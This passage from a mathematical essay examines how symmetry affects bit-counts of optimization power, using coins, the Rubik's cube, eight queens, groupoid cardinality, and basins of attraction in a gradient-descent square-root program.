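The class count is therefore Yudkowsky's measure with a different baseline. This baseline makes all orbits equally likely by giving each state a probability of 1 / (number of orbits × size of its orbit). For three coins, all heads gets 1/4, and each sequence with one head gets 1/12.

A random process called the Burnside process can produce this baseline. *Random sampling of partitions and contingency tables* (Diaconis and Howes, 2025) applies it to several counting problems. At each step, the process picks at random one of the transformations that leave the current state unchanged, then moves to a random state among those that this transformation leaves unchanged. In the long run, it visits every orbit equally often.

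For coins, the process picks a reordering that only exchanges heads with heads and tails with tails. The reordering splits the coins into cycles, groups in which each coin takes the next one's place. The process then tosses once for each cycle and gives every coin in the cycle that result. Starting from three heads, one step leads to zero, one, two or three heads with probabilities 5/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 5/16, and further steps bring all four to 1/4. Diaconis and Howes quote a theorem that, for any number of coins that all start the same, the distance from the long-run distribution shrinks about fourfold with each step.

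A more familiar derivation gives the same baseline. Suppose N coins share one unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each number of heads from 0 to N then has probability 1/(N + 1). The class count therefore suits someone who suspects the coins are biased but has no idea how, while the merged count suits someone who knows they are fair.

The difference grows quickly with the number of coins. Diaconis and Howes note that N coins have N + 1 orbits under reordering. With 100 coins, all heads scores 100 bits merged but only log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits by class. Exactly 50 heads also scores 6.66 bits by class, but it scores 3.65 bits merged because fair coins do this about 8% of the time.

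The merged score, averaged over states drawn from the uniform baseline, is never higher than the class score. This average is the entropy of the orbit probabilities, which is at most log₂ of the number of orbits, the value it reaches when all orbits are equally probable. For three coins, the average merged score is 1.81 bits and the class score is 2 bits. A merged score above the class score therefore suggests that the end state is unusually symmetric.

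### Rubik's cube

Most scrambled positions of a Rubik's cube have no symmetry, while the solved cube has as much as possible. Applying a symmetry to a position means turning the whole cube or taking its mirror image, then renaming the colors so that the centers match those of the original. A cube can be oriented in 24 ways, each with a mirror image, so there are 48 symmetries. In 2010, Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and Dethridge proved that 20 moves are enough to solve any position. They used these symmetries to shorten the computation because, as they explain in *God's Number is 20*, turning a scrambled cube upside down does not make it harder to solve.

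The cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions. The online encyclopedia MathWorld gives this number as

8! × 12! × 3⁸ × 2¹² / (2 × 3 × 2).

The eight corner pieces can be arranged in 8! ways and the 12 edge pieces in 12! ways. Each corner has three possible orientations and each edge has two. The total is divided by 12 because legal moves reach only one in 12 of these combinations. The orientations of seven corners determine that of the eighth, the orientations of 11 edges determine that of the twelfth, and the arrangement of the corners determines whether the edges have undergone an even or odd number of swaps.

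MathWorld also reports that Dan Hoey used Burnside's lemma to count 901,083,404,981,813,616 positions up to symmetry. *A005452* in OEIS, an encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the same total. Checking this number requires knowing how many positions each symmetry leaves unchanged.

| Symmetry | Number of this type | Positions each leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 |
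| Half turn about an axis through two faces | 3 | 15,288,238,080 |
| Quarter turn about such an axis | 6 | 147,456 |
| One-third turn about an axis through two corners | 8 | 3,779,136 |
| Half turn about an axis through two edges | 6 | 2,548,039,680 |
| Reflection through the center | 1 | 45,864,714,240 |
| Reflection in a plane parallel to a face | 3 | 18,345,885,696 |
| Reflection in a diagonal plane | 6 | 424,673,280 |
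| Quarter turn and reflection through the center | 6 | 442,368 |
| One-third turn and reflection through the center | 8 | 7,776 |

Reflection through the center shows how to calculate these figures. It swaps each place with the one opposite, so a position is unchanged only if pieces that start opposite each other are still opposite. The six pairs of edges can fill the six pairs of places in 6! ways, with each pair either way round (2⁶) and either both edges flipped or neither (2⁶). By the same reasoning, the four pairs of corners have 4! × 2⁴ × 3⁴ possibilities, since the twist of one corner determines that of its opposite. The corner and edge permutations have matching parity in half of the combinations, which leaves 45,864,714,240 positions, about one in 940 million.

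Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the products gives 43,252,003,439,127,053,568. Dividing this sum by 48 gives exactly the published number of orbits. The mean orbit size is 47.9999998, which is why Rokicki and colleagues describe the reduction from symmetry as a factor of "about 48".

Suppose the baseline is a thorough random scramble, which makes all positions equally likely. Every symmetry leaves the solved cube solved, so it has no other copies and scores log₂ 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 = 65.23 bits whether states are counted separately or merged. By class, it scores log₂ 901,083,404,981,813,616 = 59.64 bits. The difference of 5.58 bits is log₂ 48, because counting by class makes the solved cube as likely as a whole orbit of 48 ordinary scrambles.

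Reaching a target scramble that has no symmetry scores 65.23 bits if only that position counts as success, and 59.64 bits if its 47 copies also count. The class count matches the second figure to within a hundred-millionth of a bit.

Positions with partial symmetry fall between these two. A cube one quarter turn of a face away from solved has 12 copies, one for each face and direction, so sequence A005452 lists a single position at this distance up to symmetry. The position scores 65.23 − log₂ 12 = 61.64 bits merged and 59.64 bits by class.

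A position can have a high merged score and still be far from solved. In the superflip, every piece is in its place but all 12 edges are flipped. It was the first position that anyone proved to need 20 moves. Like the solved cube, it looks the same under all 48 symmetries, so it also scores 65.23 bits for someone who wants to reach it.

### Eight queens

The goal of the eight queens puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. It has 92 solutions. There are C(64,8) = 4,426,165,368 ways to choose eight squares from 64, so if the baseline is a random choice of squares, a player who accepts any solution scores log₂ (4,426,165,368/92) = 25.52 bits. Merging symmetric placements doesn't change this score, because the 92 solutions already include every symmetric copy of each one. A player who insists on one particular solution scores log₂ 4,426,165,368 = 32.04 bits.

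Counting by class requires the number of orbits under the eight symmetries of the square, both among the solutions and among all placements. No reflection leaves a solution unchanged, because a queen and its mirror image would attack each other along a row, column or diagonal. No quarter turn leaves one unchanged either, but a half turn preserves four solutions. Burnside's lemma therefore gives (92 + 4)/8 = 12 orbits of solutions. Eleven of them have eight members each, and the other consists of the four solutions that a half turn preserves.

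For the placements, the lemma needs three calculations besides the 4,426,165,368 that remain when nothing moves:

- A half turn groups the 64 squares into 32 pairs. An unchanged placement fills four pairs, which can happen in C(32,4) = 35,960 ways. The same is true of the left-right and top-bottom reflections.
- Each of the two quarter turns groups the squares into 16 sets of four. An unchanged placement fills two sets, in C(16,2) = 120 ways.
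- Each of the two diagonal reflections leaves eight squares in place and groups the other 56 into 28 pairs. Choosing p pairs and 8 − 2p of the squares that stay in place, and adding up the cases from p = 0 to p = 4, gives 139,448 ways.

The number of orbits is (4,426,165,368 + 3 × 35,960 + 2 × 120 + 2 × 139,448)/8 = 553,319,048. This agrees with Velucchi's *A019318*, which counts the ways to choose n squares from an n × n board up to rotation and reflection. Counting by class therefore gives any solution log₂ (553,319,048/12) = 25.46 bits.

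This is 0.06 bits below the merged count because the mean orbit size is 92/12 = 7.67 among the solutions and just under 8 among all placements, and log₂(8/7.67) = 0.06. Nearly all of the difference comes from the one solution orbit that has four members instead of eight.

The symmetric solution stands out more when the target is only that solution and its copies. This target scores 32.04 − 2 = 30.04 bits merged, compared with 29.04 for any other solution and its copies. By class, both targets score 29.04.

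Changing the baseline can reverse which count gives the higher score, even when the solutions and their symmetries stay the same. Suppose the player already knows to put exactly one queen in each row and column, which leaves 8! = 40,320 placements. A half turn preserves 384 of them, each quarter turn 12, each diagonal reflection 764, and the other two reflections none. The number of orbits is therefore (40,320 + 384 + 24 + 1,528)/8 = 5,282. Any solution now scores log₂ (40,320/92) = 8.776 bits merged and log₂ (5,282/12) = 8.782 bits by class. Symmetric placements make up a larger share of this smaller space, so its mean orbit size is 7.63, slightly below the solutions' 7.67.

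### Weighting orbits by their symmetry

The class count misrepresents the original probabilities because it gives a small orbit as much weight as a large one. Mathematicians met the same problem when they tried to define division for sets. Baez and Dolan (2000) explain in *From Finite Sets to Feynman Diagrams* that folding a row of six points in half gives three points, as 6/2 should, but folding a row of five also gives three, not 2½, because the middle point lands on itself. *Higher categorical aspects of Hall Algebras* (2015) gives a smaller example, in which swapping two of three points leaves two orbits instead of 3/2.

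Baez and Dolan count the middle point as half a point. They keep all the states and record which transformation leads from one to another, instead of merging symmetric states. The result is a groupoid, a collection of objects linked by reversible arrows. Its size, called the groupoid cardinality, is the sum over orbits of 1 / (stabilizer size). The middle point has a stabilizer of size two, because both doing nothing and folding leave it in place, so the row of five has size 1 + 1 + ½ = 2½. In general, a set S under a group G has size |S|/|G|, which they describe as a simplified version of Burnside's lemma.

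Using these weights in the class count restores the merged count. This application to optimization power is a derivation, but it takes only two steps. Since orbit size is |G| / (stabilizer size), the weight of an orbit is

1 / (stabilizer size) = (orbit size) / |G|.

Adding up the weights gives |X|/|G| for the whole space and |GT|/|G| for the merged target. The group size cancels when we divide one by the other:

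log₂ [(|X| / |G|) / (|GT| / |G|)] = log₂ (|X| / |GT|) = merged count

For the three coins, all six reorderings preserve all heads, so its weight is 1/6. Two reorderings preserve each sequence with exactly one head, so their orbit has weight 1/2. The four orbits have a total weight of 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 4/3. All heads scores log₂ ((4/3)/(1/6)) = 3 bits, and exactly one head scores log₂ ((4/3)/(1/2)) = 1.42 bits. For the queens, the solutions have a total weight of 11 + ½ = 11½ instead of 12, and the placements have a total weight of 553,270,671 instead of 553,319,048. The score is again log₂ (553,270,671/11½) = 25.52 bits.

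In some cases, the weights are already the baseline probabilities. *Groupoid Cardinality and Random Permutations* (2024) considers the n! ways to rearrange n objects, where relabeling the objects is the symmetry. The states and the transformations are equally numerous, so the weights add up to n!/n! = 1. With four cards, there are five orbits:

- the sorted order, with weight 1/24
- one pair of cards exchanged, with weight 1/4
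- two pairs exchanged, with weight 1/8
- three cards rotated among themselves, with weight 1/3
- all four cards rotated, with weight 1/4

Each weight is the probability that a good shuffle produces that kind of order. If we rank orders by the number of two-card swaps needed to sort them, with fewer swaps ranking higher, all orders in an orbit tie, so the ranking condition holds. Sorting the four cards then scores log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits when symmetric states are merged and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits when they are counted by class.

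A full deck of 52 cards has 281,589 orbits, one for each way of writing 52 as a sum of positive whole numbers, where each number is the length of a cycle of cards. A sorted deck scores log₂ 52! = 225.58 bits merged but only log₂ 281,589 = 18.10 bits by class. The class count would be right for a shuffling machine that left the deck sorted once in every 281,589 shuffles.

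## Systems with several symmetric attractors

Coins and playing cards stay where someone puts them, so the earlier counts did not need to account for how the end state came about. However, a ball in a valley or a program stepping toward a root moves by itself. If such a system has several symmetric attractors, its starting point may entirely determine which one it reaches. A score based on the whole state space then includes bits that the system's own motion did not supply.

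### Splitting the score at the basin

Let X be the size of the state space, B the size of one basin of attraction, and A the size of the attractor region inside it, meaning the states that count as having arrived. With a uniform baseline, reaching that one attractor scores log₂ (X/A). Multiplying and dividing by B splits the score in two:

log₂ (X/A) = log₂ (X/B) + log₂ (B/A)

The first term is the choice of basin, and the second is the contraction within it. This split and the calculations below are derived from the published definitions.

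Suppose eight identical hollows cover a tray, and a ball dropped onto it rolls to the bottom of one of them, where it comes to rest in a patch that takes up 1/64 of the hollow's area. If the target is the patch in one particular hollow, the score is log₂ (8 × 64) = 9 bits, of which 3 specify the hollow and 6 come from rolling to the bottom. If the target includes the patches in all eight hollows, it is eight times as large and the score is 6 bits.

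In general, if k symmetric basins fill the space, then X = kB. Merging the attractors lowers the score relative to the state space by the usual log₂ k, from log₂ (kB/A) to log₂ (kB/kA). The score relative to the basin does not change, because merging multiplies the sizes of both the basin and the attractor region by k.

Both ratios have come up informally in discussions of Flint's definition. In a comment under the essay, Flint suggests comparing the size of the target set with that of the basin, which gives the second term. In another discussion, a participant asked whether to compare the target set with the total configuration space instead, which gives the whole sum.

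A system can score many bits without any contraction. *The ground of optimization* discusses AI researcher Daniel Filan's observation that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a bottle. Flint replies that the target and the basin are the same set here, since water already inside stays inside and water outside does not return. If the bottle takes up 1/32,768 of a room, each molecule in it scores 15 bits relative to the room. All 15 bits come from the first term, and the contraction is 0 bits.

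The contraction term also has a weakness, which one commenter on Flint's essay noted. Adding dummy variables that the system always resets to zero makes the basin arbitrarily large without changing the size of the target. A program that clears an unused 64-bit variable would gain 64 bits this way, so one has to choose the state space before calculating the score.

### The square-root program

Flint's program can be worked out exactly. Its function (x² − 2)² has the slope 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the guess:

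next guess = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

The factor in brackets depends only on x², so reversing the sign of a guess reverses the sign of every later guess and changes nothing else. The reflection from x to −x therefore meets the dynamics condition.

A guess stays where it is if it is 0 or if the factor equals 1, which happens at √2 and −√2. The derivative of the update, 1.008 − 0.012x², determines which of these points attract nearby guesses. At either root it is 0.984, so each step shrinks a small error by 1.6%, and both roots are attractors. At 0 it is 1.008, so a nearby guess gets 0.8% farther from 0 with each step.

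Farther out, each step reduces the guess's absolute value as long as the factor lies between −1 and 1, which holds when x² is between 2 and 502. At |x| = √502 ≈ 22.41, the factor is exactly −1 and the guess would switch sign forever. Beyond that, the guess grows in absolute value at every step until Python stops with an overflow error. Flint writes that the first guess "can be any number whatsoever", but also that every basin has an outer rim. For this program, the rim is at about 22.4.

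When |x| exceeds √252 ≈ 15.87, the factor is negative and the next guess has the opposite sign, so the basins are not simply the positive and negative numbers.

| Starting guess | Example | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15.87 | 1, 1.004, 1.008 … | √2 |
| 15.87 to 21.00 | 20, −11.84, −5.30 … | −√2 |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | 21.5, −18.08, 5.42 … | √2 |
| 22.12 to 22.41 | 22.2, −21.39, 17.57 … | either root, in ever narrower alternating bands |
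| above 22.41 | 23, −25.48, 40.51 … | nowhere |

Negative starts give the mirror image of this table. Each root's basin therefore consists of many separate pieces. Reflection maps each basin onto the other, so both have the same total width of 22.41.

The program can also stop at 0, where the slope is zero because the function has a peak there. It stops whenever the slope is below 10⁻⁸ in magnitude, and near 0 the slope is about −8x, so any guess within 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of 0 qualifies. Even without this rule, a start at exactly 0 could not reach either root. Reflection leaves that start unchanged, so it must leave the whole path unchanged, which means every point on the path is 0, the only number equal to its own negative. Some distant starts, such as those extremely close to 15.87, also lead to guesses near 0. Only about one in 8 billion starts between −22.4 and 22.4 ends there, too few to affect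 the scores.

Flint writes that a program with time to converge fully will give exactly the same answer with or without a disturbance. This is false if the disturbance moves the guess into the other root's basin, as replacing the guess with 20 does. In the comments, readers question whether the last digit always comes out the same, and Flint concedes that most numerical algorithms are not quite that stable, but they do not discuss the answer's sign.

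To score the program, we assume that all guesses in the two basins are equally likely. The basins have a combined width of 44.81. The stopping interval around each root, calculated earlier, extends 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ to either side, so it is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ wide.

| Target | Compared with | Ratio of widths | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2 only | both basins | 44.81 / (1.25 × 10⁻⁹) | 35.06 |
| either root | both basins | 44.81 / (2.5 × 10⁻⁹) | 34.06 |
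| √2 only | its own basin | 22.41 / (1.25 × 10⁻⁹) | 34.06 |

### Credit for the starting point

The figure of 35.06 bits correctly measures how small a target √2 is among all the guesses in both basins, but it overstates how much the program narrows the guesses down. From a random start, the program ends at each root half the time, so it compresses a range of 44.81 into two intervals with a total width of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 34.06 bits. When a run begins at 1.0 and ends at √2, whoever chose 1.0 supplied the other bit by starting in the right basin.

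Measuring contraction from the joint basin to a single attractor therefore overstates it by log₂ k bits. For the tray, this gives 9 bits instead of 6. The mistake is easy to make with Flint's definition, because the essay describes the basin as all possible starting guesses but the target as one root. The basin and the target should either both include the mirror image or both exclude it.

One more line of code, replacing the program's final answer with its absolute value, would add the missing bit, because every start in either basin would then lead to √2. The basin of √2 would be 44.81 wide, and the contraction would really be 35.06 bits. Python's built-in square-root function, which Flint uses to introduce the example, always returns the positive root.

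According to MathWorks' documentation for MATLAB, its ordinary solvers generally find the optimum in the basin where they start, while its global solvers search more than one basin. Suppose a function has 16 equally large basins, one of which contains the best minimum. An ordinary solver with a random start has a 1 in 16 chance of finding that minimum. A solver that searches all 16 basins and keeps the best result always finds it, so it should be credited with 4 bits for choosing the basin. If all 16 minima are symmetric copies, they are equally good, and searching more basins adds no bits unless the solver also has a rule for preferring one of them.

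### Attractors reached with unequal probability

Some processes reach certain attractors more often than others but don't always reach the same one. Relative entropy gives them a score between that of a process that reaches all k attractors equally often and that of one that always reaches the same attractor. If P is the distribution of the process's end states and Q is the baseline distribution, the relative entropy D(P‖Q) is the average of log₂(P/Q) over the end states, weighted by P. When the baseline is uniform and the end states are spread evenly over a target, D(P‖Q) equals the ordinary score, because P/Q is 1 divided by the target's share of the space at every state in the target.

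Relative entropy splits at the basin in the same way as the score does. Let pᵢ be the probability of ending in basin i and qᵢ its baseline probability. The probability of any state is the probability of its basin times the probability of the state given the basin. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging gives the chain rule:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ/qᵢ) + Σ pᵢ Dᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the relative entropy within basin i, which equals log₂ (B/A) if the results are spread evenly over the attractor region. If the k basins are equally likely under the baseline, every qᵢ is 1/k and the first sum becomes

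Σ pᵢ log₂ (k pᵢ) = log₂ k + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = log₂ k − H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is the entropy of the choice between attractors. A process that reaches all of them equally often has H(p) = log₂ k and scores 0 bits for selection. A process that always reaches the same one has H(p) = 0 and scores the full log₂ k.

For a 90/10 split between two attractors, H(p) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so the selection contributes 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits. A square-root program that reached √2 in 90% of runs would score 34.06 + 0.53 = 34.59 bits. The contribution grows slowly at first as the split becomes more uneven, reaching 0.19 bits at 75/25 and 0.92 bits at 99/1.

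The 0.53 bits are an average over runs, and a single run can be evidence against the bias. Ending at the favored attractor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as under the baseline, which is 0.85 bits of evidence for a bias. Ending at the other is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely, which is −2.32 bits. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the average of 0.53. If we instead named the target attractor after each run and awarded a full bit for hitting it, a fair coin would get the same score as a perfectly reliable machine.

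Estimating the bias from a few runs also produces spurious bits. An unbiased process with two attractors splits ten runs 5–5 only about a quarter of the time, and any other split looks like selection. Putting the observed frequencies into the formula gives such a process an average of 0.08 bits.

Relative entropy is also affected by patterns unrelated to symmetry. Flint's program stops at the first guess that passes its test, and the error shrinks by only 1.6% per step, so the final guesses lie in the outer 1.6% of the stopping interval. This adds roughly 6 bits to Dᵢ, although a guess at the edge of the interval is no better than one in the middle. The pattern doesn't change the selection term, so it is useful to report that term separately.

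Nor does a bias in the results have to come from the process. If someone picks starting guesses evenly from 0 to 22.4, about 76% of the runs end at √2 and 24% at −√2, because of the bands in the table. The selection term is 0.21 bits, and the choice of positive starts accounts for all of it. To isolate the system's own contribution, one can use the share of starts in each basin as qᵢ. Flint's program then scores 0 for selection whatever the starts are, since every run ends in the basin where it began. (For a physical system, forcing a choice between two equal wells also has a minimum energy cost.)

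### Basins that do not fill the space

If the k basins cover only a fraction c of the state space, each has size B = cX/k, and the first term becomes

log₂ (X/B) = log₂ k + log₂ (1/c)

Merging the attractors still removes log₂ k bits. The remaining log₂ (1/c) bits are for starting in any of the basins at all.

If the first guess can be anything from −50 to 50, the two basins cover 44.8% of the range, so reaching √2 scores 1 + 1.16 + 34.06 = 36.22 bits, and reaching either root scores 35.22. A wider range would raise both scores, even though the program would be the same and more of its runs would crash. The 1.16 bits are therefore not evidence of a better program, and the 44.8% success rate should be reported with the score.

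Gaps can also appear near the attractors. Flint describes the possible starts as all the floating-point numbers the computer can represent, and these are far denser near 0. In the standard 64-bit format, there are as many between one billionth and two billionths as between 1 and 2. Of those between −22.4 and 22.4, about 97% are so close to 0 that the program stops at once and returns its starting guess. Treating every representable number in that range as equally likely changes the baseline but not the program or its symmetry. The basins of the two roots then cover only 3.3% of the starts, and reaching √2 scores 40.58 bits: 1 for the choice of root, 4.91 for avoiding the starts near 0, and 34.67 for contraction.

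In *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) keep failed starts separate from those that reach an attractor. Their algorithm runs a system from many starting points, numbers the attractors from 1, and assigns 0 to any start from which the system diverges. One of their test systems has a single attractor at the center of a circle with radius 1. Points inside the circle move to the center, and points outside move away forever. In a square with sides of length 4 around the circle, the basin covers π/16 of the area, so the first term is log₂(16/π) = 2.35 bits. Because there is only one attractor, none of these bits come from a choice between copies, and merging cannot remove any of them.

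### Basin stability

A uniform distribution of starts is often unrealistic. Most disturbances push a system only a short way, and Morr and colleagues note that the possible disturbances often cluster around attractors. They review basin stability, the probability that a start drawn from a chosen distribution lies in a given basin. If S is the basin stability, the first term of the split becomes −log₂ S. When k symmetric basins fill the space and the distribution has the same symmetry, S is 1/k and the term is log₂ k as before.

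A distribution centered on one attractor breaks the symmetry. Suppose Flint's program has settled at √2, and someone then moves the guess by a random amount of up to 5 in either direction and lets the program run again. The new guess lies between −3.59 and 6.41, all values from which the program keeps the sign it starts with. The basin stability of √2 is 6.41/10 = 0.64, and that of −√2 is 0.36. With all the disturbed guesses as the baseline, the scores are:

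| End state | Choice of basin | Contraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2 | 0.64 | 32.26 | 32.90 |
| −√2 | 1.48 | 31.42 | 32.90 |

The totals agree because the two stopping intervals are equally wide and all guesses in the range are equally likely. Merging still lowers each total by 1 bit, although the basins no longer have equal weight. The two end states can therefore have the same baseline probability even when their basin stabilities differ.

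√2 and −√2 have different probabilities if small disturbances are more common than large ones. If the disturbances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the basin stabilities are 0.92 and 0.08, and a guess near −√2 is e⁴ ≈ 55 times less likely than one near √2. Reaching −√2 therefore scores 5.77 bits more than reaching √2. Merging the two lowers the score of √2 by only 0.03 bits and that of −√2 by 5.80, so log₂ k is the wrong correction for both.

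The baseline distribution also affects how much of a bias counts as selection. If the program were modified to return to √2 after 90% of the disturbances of up to 5, a 50/50 baseline would give 0.53 bits. But the original program already returns after 64% of them, and using its basin stabilities as qᵢ gives 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.64) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.36) = 0.26 bits, about half as much.

A large first term usually indicates low robustness, because few starts lead to the attractor. Morr and colleagues study a simple model of the Atlantic currents that carry warm, salty water north. As more fresh water enters the North Atlantic, the basin stability of the state with strong currents shrinks to zero, and the state then disappears. Shortly before that, −log₂ S grows without limit, so finding the currents still strong after a random start would score more and more bits as the strong state became easier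 to lose. In their model of predators and prey, basin stability is a weaker warning, because it is still well above zero when the state where both species survive disappears.

Merging attractors can change robustness far more than it changes the score. A review posted under *The ground of optimization* observes that a disturbance can stop a system from reaching its target only if it pushes the system out of the basin. Morr and colleagues define the minimal critical shock as the distance from an attractor to the nearest start outside its basin. For √2 alone it is 1.41, because a guess slightly below 0 leads to the other root. If either root counts, and we ignore the rare starts that end at 0, the program still reaches its target after any disturbance smaller than 22.405 − 1.414 = 20.99. Accepting the second root therefore lowers the score by 1 bit and makes the smallest harmful disturbance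 about 15 times larger.

For systems too complicated to solve, basin stability must be estimated by simulation. Morr and colleagues simulate 100,000 starting points for each setting of their example models and note that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For two symmetric basins, the standard error is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000), or 0.16 percentage points. A measured split of 50.1 to 49.9 is consistent with symmetry, while a split of 51 to 49 means that the basins or the distribution of starting points are not symmetric.

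## Continuous symmetries such as rotation and scaling

Under a continuous symmetry, a state can have infinitely many copies, so orbit volume replaces orbit size. Orbit volume is length if the orbit is a curve, area if it is a surface, and so on in higher dimensions. Yudkowsky's definition still applies, with volumes instead of counts. The disc, ring and flow calculations below are derived from it and are not published results.

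### Orbit volume

Suppose a puck can lie anywhere on a disc of radius 1, with equal areas equally likely, and someone wants it within 1/16 of the center. The target covers (1/16)² = 1/256 of the disc, so hitting it scores 8 bits. Rotating the disc about its center never moves a puck into or out of the target, so we can merge all positions that differ by a rotation. Each orbit is then a circle, identified by its radius. If we treat all radii from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the target takes up 1/16 of the range and the score drops to 4 bits.

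Merging should not have changed the score, because the target already contained every rotated copy of its states. The score dropped because treating all radii as equally likely changed the baseline. A thin ring near the edge covers more area than an equally thin ring near the center, and a uniform distribution over radii leaves out this difference, just as counting classes leaves out orbit size. To correct this, we weight each radius by the area of its ring. The ring between r and r + dr has area 2πr dr, out of a total of π, so the radius has probability density 2r. The probability of a radius below 1/16 is then (1/16)² = 1/256, and the score is 8 bits again.

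In an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the orbits are spheres whose surface grows as rⁿ⁻¹, so the density of the radius is nrⁿ⁻¹. A central target of radius ρ scores

- n log₂ (1/ρ) bits if the radius keeps the volume of its orbit
- log₂ (1/ρ) bits if all radii are equally likely.

For ρ = 1/16, this is 12 bits against 4 in three dimensions, and 400 against 4 in a hundred.

The class count also becomes ambiguous. One can count finitely many orbits, but there are many ways to label a continuous family of circles. Labeling each circle by its radius gives 4 bits. Labeling it by the area inside it gives 8, and labeling it by the square root of its radius gives 2, since √(1/16) = 1/4. All three label the same circles, so "every orbit is equally likely" has a meaning only after someone chooses a labeling.

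### How the score grows with precision

Now suppose the puck has to stop at a particular point halfway to the edge, with a tolerance of ε = 1/1024. The target is a tiny disc with ε² = 2⁻²⁰ of the area, so it scores 20 bits. If all rotated copies count as well, the target is a ring of radii from ½ − ε to ½ + ε. Its share of the area is

(½ + ε)² − (½ − ε)² = 2ε = 2⁻⁹

and it scores 9 bits.

The number of bits removed by merging, 11 in this case, depends on the tolerance as well as the symmetry. Halving the tolerance raises the separate count to 22 bits and the merged count to 10. The gap grows to 12 because the separate target shrinks in two directions, while the ring shrinks only in width.

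To get the general rule, let the state space have n dimensions, and let the orbit have d dimensions and volume V. Write cₙ for the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, so that c₁ = 2 and c₂ = π. The separate target is a small ball of volume cₙεⁿ. The merged target is a thin tube around the orbit, with a volume of about V × cₙ₋ₐ × εⁿ⁻ᵃ, where a = d. Dividing the second by the first gives

separate − merged ≈ d log₂ (1/ε) + log₂ (V cₙ₋ₐ / cₙ)

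For the ring, V is the circumference π, so the difference is 10 + log₂ (π × 2/π) = 11 bits. Halving the tolerance removes one more bit for each dimension of the orbit. An orbit under a finite group has d = 0, and V is the number of copies, so the formula gives log₂ of that number at any tolerance small enough to keep the copies apart.

An orbit can have fewer dimensions than the group. Rotations in three-dimensional space form a three-dimensional group, but rotating a ball about the axis through a point does not move that point. The point's orbit is therefore a two-dimensional sphere, and merging removes two bits each time the target's width is halved. The center of the disc is an orbit by itself, so a target of radius 1/1024 centered there scores 20 bits with or without merging.

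The square tile and a round one show the same contrast. With an angular tolerance of half a degree either way, the square tile scores 8.49 bits when its equivalent orientations are counted separately and 6.49 when they are merged, as before. The round tile fits at every angle, so merging removes all 8.49 bits. With a tolerance of a quarter of a degree, the separate count rises to 9.49 bits for both tiles. Merging still removes 2 bits for the square tile, but all 9.49 for the round one.

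### Orbits of infinite volume

A circle has a finite length, so a uniform distribution over it is possible. For shifts along an endless line, the orbit of any point is the whole line, and no probability distribution gives every one-meter stretch of it the same chance. If that chance were positive, the infinitely many stretches would add up to more than 1, and if it were zero, they would add up to 0. The score is therefore undefined for these shifts, because it needs a uniform distribution as its baseline.

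One remedy for an infinite orbit is to consider only a finite region, but the score then depends on the size of the region chosen. Stopping a train on a particular meter of track scores 10 bits if the track is 1,024 meters long and 11 bits if it is 2,048 meters long. The ends of the track also break the symmetry, because a shift can move the train past them. Joining the ends into a loop would restore the symmetry, but it would also replace the infinite orbit with one of finite length.

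Scaling causes the same problem, since multiplying a size by a constant shifts its logarithm. Suppose sizes run from 1 to 1,024, which is ten doublings. If the logarithm is uniformly distributed, each doubling has probability 1/10, so landing in any one of them scores 3.32 bits. If the size itself is uniformly distributed, landing between 1 and 2 scores about 10 bits and landing between 512 and 1,024 scores about 1 bit, so scaling fails the baseline condition.

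Even when the region is very large, someone has to choose its proportions, and that choice affects the score. Consider rectangles of width a and height b, where only the shape matters, and suppose the target is any rectangle at least as wide as it is high. If both sides can be anything up to L, half the rectangles qualify and the score is 1 bit. If the width can reach 2L and the height L, three quarters qualify and the score is 0.42 bits. L cancels in both cases, so making the region infinitely large does not determine which score to use.

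### A flow that preserves area but has an attractor

Let the rectangle change over time, with its width growing and its height shrinking at the same relative rate:

da/dt = a and db/dt = −b

After time t, the width has grown by a factor of eᵗ and the height has shrunk by the same factor. Any region in the plane of possible (a, b) pairs stretches in one direction as much as it narrows in the other, so its area stays the same. With area as the baseline, the flow therefore contributes 0 bits of contraction.

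The shape, measured by the ratio r = b/a, behaves differently. It obeys dr/dt = −2r, which does not involve the rectangle's size, so scaling meets the dynamics condition. By t = 5 ln 2 ≈ 3.47, the width has grown 32-fold and the height has shrunk 32-fold, so the ratio is 1,024 times smaller. If ratios from 0 to 1 were equally likely at the start, they all lie between 0 and 1/1024 by this time. With the same uniform baseline, that is 10 bits of optimization. The ratio keeps shrinking toward an attractor at 0.

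The discrepancy comes from discarding the size. In terms of the width a and the ratio r, a small piece of area is da db = a da dr. Suppose the widths start between 1 and 2 and the ratios between 0 and 1, so the area is (2² − 1²)/2 = 1.5. At t = 5 ln 2, the widths run from 32 to 64 and the ratios from 0 to 1/1024, so the area is still (64² − 32²)/2 × 1/1024 = 1.5. The range of ratios has shrunk by a factor of 1,024, but the range of a² has grown by the same factor, and the shape alone doesn't show that growth.

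Sloan's *Dynamical Similarity* (2018) studies this effect in general and shows that removing scale from a suitable frictionless system leaves equations with a friction-like term that describes the motion along the scale direction. It also gives the reverse construction, which embeds the reduced system in the original one. *Dynamical Similarity in Multisymplectic Field Theory* (2025) describes a reduced system that reproduces the dynamics without reference to overall scale.

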